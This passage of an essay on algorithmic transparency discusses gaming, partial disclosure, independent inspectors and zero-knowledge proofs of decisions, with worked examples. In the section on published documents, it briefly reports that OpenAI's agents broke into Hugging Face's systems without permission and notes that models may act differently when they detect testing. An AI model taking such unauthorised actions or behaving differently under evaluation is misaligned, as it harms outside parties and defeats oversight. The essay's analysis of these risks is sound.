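| Pattern of errors | What it suggests | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind, for every group | The rule is sound and hard to game | Publish it, or explain why people could easily defeat it |
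| Many errors of both kinds | The operator made too little effort, and gaming could hardly make things worse | Publish the details in most cases |
| A moderate number, mostly of one kind | The operator may be protecting itself | Justify the imbalance and disclose enough for others to check |
| A moderate number, with more for a disadvantaged group | The operator has probably neglected that group | Justify the gap, and show the details at least to an oversight body |

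Accurate rules usually rely on facts that are hard to fake. This explains the first row, which may seem surprising because an accurate rule is the one an operator would most want to protect. If a charity hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, few applicants will do that just to get the job. If it asks for only ten hours in total, many people who don't care about its work will qualify, so the rule will be both inaccurate and easy to game.

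An exception is a sign that stops working once the people it identifies learn about it. If only gang members use a certain hideout, police can identify the gang almost perfectly by watching who goes in, until the gang learns about this and moves. Phone numbers that appear on many false claims are similar. An agency that relied on them could meet its burden of justifying secrecy by explaining how easily a gang could change them.

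An uneven profile doesn't prove that the operator has done anything wrong. It may be right to pay some ineligible families so that fewer eligible ones go without food, and an operator may have less data about a small group. But the operator has to explain and justify the unevenness. If its rule already approves many people it shouldn't, the operator evidently tolerates that kind of mistake, which weakens its argument that the rule must stay secret because gaming would cause more of them.

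A company with an accurate rule has a stronger claim to some secrecy, because competitors could copy its work. A public body that designed its own rule has no such claim, since the public has already paid for the work.

The scheme relies on somebody knowing which decisions were wrong. An agency can have experienced staff thoroughly review a sample of cases. It also needs some random audits to find the false claims that its AI missed. A difference in referral rates, such as the one the DWP found between UK and non-UK nationals, doesn't by itself show a difference in error rates. The department would also need to know how often the model was wrong about each group.

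### What an operator can safely publish

Cofone and Strandburg think operators should always publish the error profile for important decisions, because nobody can use it to work out what to write on a form. They see little risk in publishing where the training data came from, how well it represents the people affected, what outcome the AI predicts and how the operator tests it. An operator can also disclose any factors in the rule that people can't change.

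Cofone and Strandburg go slightly too far in saying that error profiles raise no legitimate concern about gaming. Suppose an agency reports that its AI misses 40% of false claims by pensioners and 5% of those by students. Pensioners would learn that they have a good chance of getting away with cheating. Cofone and Strandburg discussed this argument for keeping audit scores secret in 2019. The agency could deter pensioners from cheating by publishing a minimum audit rate that applies to everyone, or it could give the figures for each group only to inspectors.

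Disclosure can also happen in phases. The operator first publishes the low-risk information, and has to release more only if that information raises questions that can't be answered without more detail. Those details might go to a regulator, to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or to a court that bars the parties from passing them on.

### Letting only inspectors see everything

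Cofone and Strandburg prefer public disclosure but turn to inspectors when publication would do harm. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, began with the presumption that operators should publish everything, but concluded that in most cases only oversight bodies should see the full data and model. The people affected would get an explanation of the decisions made about them.

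De Laat argued that published data could expose people's private lives, that companies wouldn't give up their methods, and that people who knew a rule would manipulate the facts it uses. He made an exception to the last concern for hotel and restaurant rankings, because an owner who knows the criteria will clean the rooms or serve better food. He also worried that publishing a rule that counts a person's race against them would stigmatise everyone of that race.

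The argument about gaming is weaker than it was in 2017. De Laat applied it only while operators lacked rules that could withstand manipulation, and he saw research on such rules as a promise for the future. The strategy-robust rule in the Nairobi experiment has since worked fairly well after disclosure. His argument about stigma is also hard to accept, because secrecy would hide from people the fact they would most want to object to. They would have to rely on the oversight body to object for them.

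*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes letting people test a system without reading its rule. Suppose a claimant scores 0.73 and needs 0.80, and her records wrongly include another woman's wages. She could ask for a new score without those wages to see whether the mistake changed the result. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would run such tests for her. A regulator could then limit the number of tests and notice anyone using them to search for the threshold.

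### Announcing part of a rule

An operator can also tell everyone something true but incomplete. For example, a technology firm might tell candidates that its interview will cover lists and binary trees without revealing the questions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an announcement can produce better decisions than either full disclosure or silence.

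This example scales up the numbers from one of their proofs. A loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and each point she adds to her score costs her £10. Applicants who start with 30 points or more are good risks. One applicant starts at 0 and another at 40. The lender's real cutoff is 50, but both applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

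| What the lender announces | Unqualified applicant, who starts at 0 | Qualified applicant, who starts at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes up to 70 and gets a loan | Goes up to 70 and gets a loan |
| "The cutoff is 50" | Goes up to 50 and gets a loan | Goes up to 50 and gets a loan |
| "The cutoff is not 70" | Goes up to 10 and gets no loan | Goes up to 50 and gets a loan |

After the last announcement, both applicants think a cutoff of 10 is twice as likely as one of 50. The unqualified applicant can spend £100 for a two-thirds chance of the loan, which gains her £567 on average, or £500 to be certain of it, which gains her £500. She spends £100 and doesn't get the loan. The qualified applicant can be certain of the loan for only £100, so she spends that and gets it.

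Cohen and colleagues also proved two results for rules that compare a single score with a cutoff at or above the true standard. Publishing the cutoff always minimizes wrongful refusals, because an applicant who won't make the effort to reach a cutoff she is sure of won't make it when she is unsure. Saying nothing never leads to more wrongful approvals than publishing the cutoff. Wrongly refusing someone money for food does more harm than wrongly approving it, so an agency that makes those decisions has a reason to publish its cutoff.

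A lender would struggle to use partial announcements in practice. It would have to know what applicants believe, and finding the best announcement can be computationally intractable, although a fast method exists if applicants think all possible cutoffs are equally likely. A partial announcement also works only on applicants who don't ask why the lender chose it. An applicant who knew how the lender chose could work out that the real cutoff was 50.

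### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An agency could show inspectors one rule and apply another. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a cryptographic method for detecting this without publishing the rule. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examines a simplified version of the method.

The method uses a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency puts its rule and a long random number through a formula that produces a string of digits, and publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the rule, and the random number stops people from checking their guesses. The agency can't find a different rule that produces the same string, so it can't swap the rule later. The method also uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing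 anything else. The two work together like this:

1. Before it makes any decisions, the agency publishes a commitment to its secret rule.
2. A claimant sends in her facts, along with her own signed commitment to them.
3. The agency applies the rule to her facts and sends her a signed decision.
4. In a public log that nobody can overwrite, it records commitments to her facts, the rule and the decision. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that this rule and these facts lead to this decision.
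5. Anyone can check the proof, and check that every entry in the log uses the commitment from the first step.
6. If the claimant's entry is missing or wrong, she can take her facts and the signed decision to a judge.

A simple case shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose the secret rule adds 12 points to a claim's risk score for each house move and 30 for each late declaration. A claimant who has moved twice and declared late once scores 54. The agency wants to prove that her score is right without revealing the 12 or the 30.

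The agency picks two random numbers, say 481 and 907, and publishes commitments to them, along with the score she would get if these were the weights, which is 2 × 481 + 907, or 1,869. A checker then tosses a coin. On heads, the agency reveals the two random numbers, and the checker confirms that they give 1,869. On tails, it reveals only the sums 12 + 481 = 493 and 30 + 907 = 937, and the checker confirms that these give 2 × 493 + 937, or 1,923, which is 54 more than 1,869.

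With a suitable formula, the checker can add commitments together without opening them, so he can also confirm that 493 and 937 contain the weights the agency committed to. An agency that had given a false score could prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds, each with new random numbers, is about one in a million. The checker never learns the weights, because he sees either random numbers or weights hidden by random numbers. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that even the size of 493 gives no hint.)

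The proof hides the weights, but claimants can still work them out from the scores. If a second claimant has moved once, declared late once and scored 42, the two claimants can subtract one score from the other and learn that a house move counts for 12 points. The agency would do better to prove only that each score was above or below its threshold. That takes a more elaborate proof, and people could still learn something about the weights from the decisions.

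Kroll's full method also covers random draws. The agency would use a function whose results look random but come with a proof that the agency calculated them correctly. It could then show a claimant audited three times in a row that the draws were fair.

### The cost of proofs for large models

A computer can quickly prove the result of a rule with 20 weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and the best-known proofs for such models are slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 44 minutes to prove one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. Another system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds to prepare its commitments and 803 seconds to produce a proof for each token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, an answer of 2,000 tokens would need about 23 days of preparation and more than 18 days of proving.

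Checking a proof takes far less time than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-weight model and 2.36 seconds to check it. The paper's own method prepares its commitment in about 6 milliseconds and checks a proof in about 12. However, its proofs are larger, at around 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. They also include some of the model's weights, which is a drawback for an operator that wants to hide them.

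*NanoZK* (2026) instead splits the proof by layer so that many computers can work on it at once. Checking the proofs for a small 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to claims about training, so an auditor can confirm how well a secret model performs on public text.

An agency could reduce the work of proving its decisions by committing to every decision but producing proofs only for a random sample that an inspector picks afterwards. The chance of being checked would discourage the agency from switching rules, as random audits discourage claimants from cheating.

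A proof of this kind doesn't show that the rule is fair. A rule that adds 50 points for a foreign surname would pass, as long as the agency applied it to everyone. So would a decision based on another woman's wages, because the proof only confirms that the result follows from the facts the agency used. An agency could reveal only the weight it gives nationality, to show that it is zero, but people would still need to check that another fact, such as the language of a claim, isn't acting as a proxy for nationality.

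### What AI companies disclose

Developers of general-purpose AI models have started to use several of these forms of partial disclosure. Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, after a user had extracted an earlier document of this kind. The constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, explains how Claude should behave and why. It says Claude should consider whether people exercise power openly or rely on concealment and misdirection when judging whether a use of power is legitimate. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. Anthropic has also published the system prompts, or standing instructions, that it gives Claude in its own apps.

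These documents tell people what a company intends. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could check what the company does. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

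OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies leave much unpublished, including the weights of their leading models and most details of their training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" across the industry, listing gaps in what the public knows about how companies acquire data, keep their models safe and secure, and test them before release, and about how the models affect society afterwards. Constitutions and system prompts fill few of these gaps.

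They also leave out the instructions that other organisations write. If a benefits agency built its audit AI on Claude, a claimant could read the constitution but not the agency's prompt, which might list the signs of fraud the AI should look for. METR's inspectors at Anthropic would be examining the developer, so they might never check how the agency treated its claimants. The claimant would need an inspector with access to the agency.

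### When published documents mislead

A model may behave differently from what its published rules describe, even if the company trained it on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although the public Model Spec gave them no permission to break into another company's computers. An inspector therefore has to test a model as well as read its rules, though test results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested.

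A public register of AI systems can mislead by leaving things out. In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register, which covers 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences*. About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use, so their effects on people depend largely on what those employees do with the results. Few entries mention how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a mistake, and many include nothing about uncertainty. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses.

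One entry covers a border agency system called Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data. The register barely explains how officers review the flags, so a traveller can learn that the system exists but not whether an officer may disregard a flag. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so they can't say how well officers use the system. But their findings show that a government can disclose hundreds of systems and still omit what a person would need to challenge one.

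The register also doesn't list Chinook, despite widespread concern about the tool, which Canada's immigration department has used to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. Das and colleagues couldn't tell whether the government had excluded Chinook or described it under another name.

### Keeping inspectors independent

Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that inspectors can have their own principal-agent problem. An auditor that wants the operator to rehire it has a reason to be lenient, and so does an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill. An agency that inspects another part of the same government may not want to embarrass it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that government inspectors are best suited to inspecting private companies, that rules should cover how auditors are paid, and that people who represent a group should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty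 to it.

Redaction creates a similar difficulty. A company may need to remove details of a security flaw from a report, but readers can't tell whether it has also removed something embarrassing. The company could state how many passages it removed and why, which would be a form of second-order publicity, and a judge or regulator could check that statement against the full text.

Inspectors may also never get the information they need, as happened to the judges in the SyRI case. A legal right to demand documents would help, but an inspector has to know what to ask for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, who can point out things an inspector hasn't thought to ask about. They also recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, so that people can test a system without the developer's permission.

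Some inspectors will have access to an audit AI but lack the expertise to judge it. They have to understand both machine learning and the benefits system, and Cofone and Strandburg warn that few people may know both. A data scientist might confirm that the AI predicts false claims accurately without noticing that it treats a hostel's shared phone as a sign of fraud. A welfare adviser would recognise the hostel's number but might not know how to check how the model uses it.
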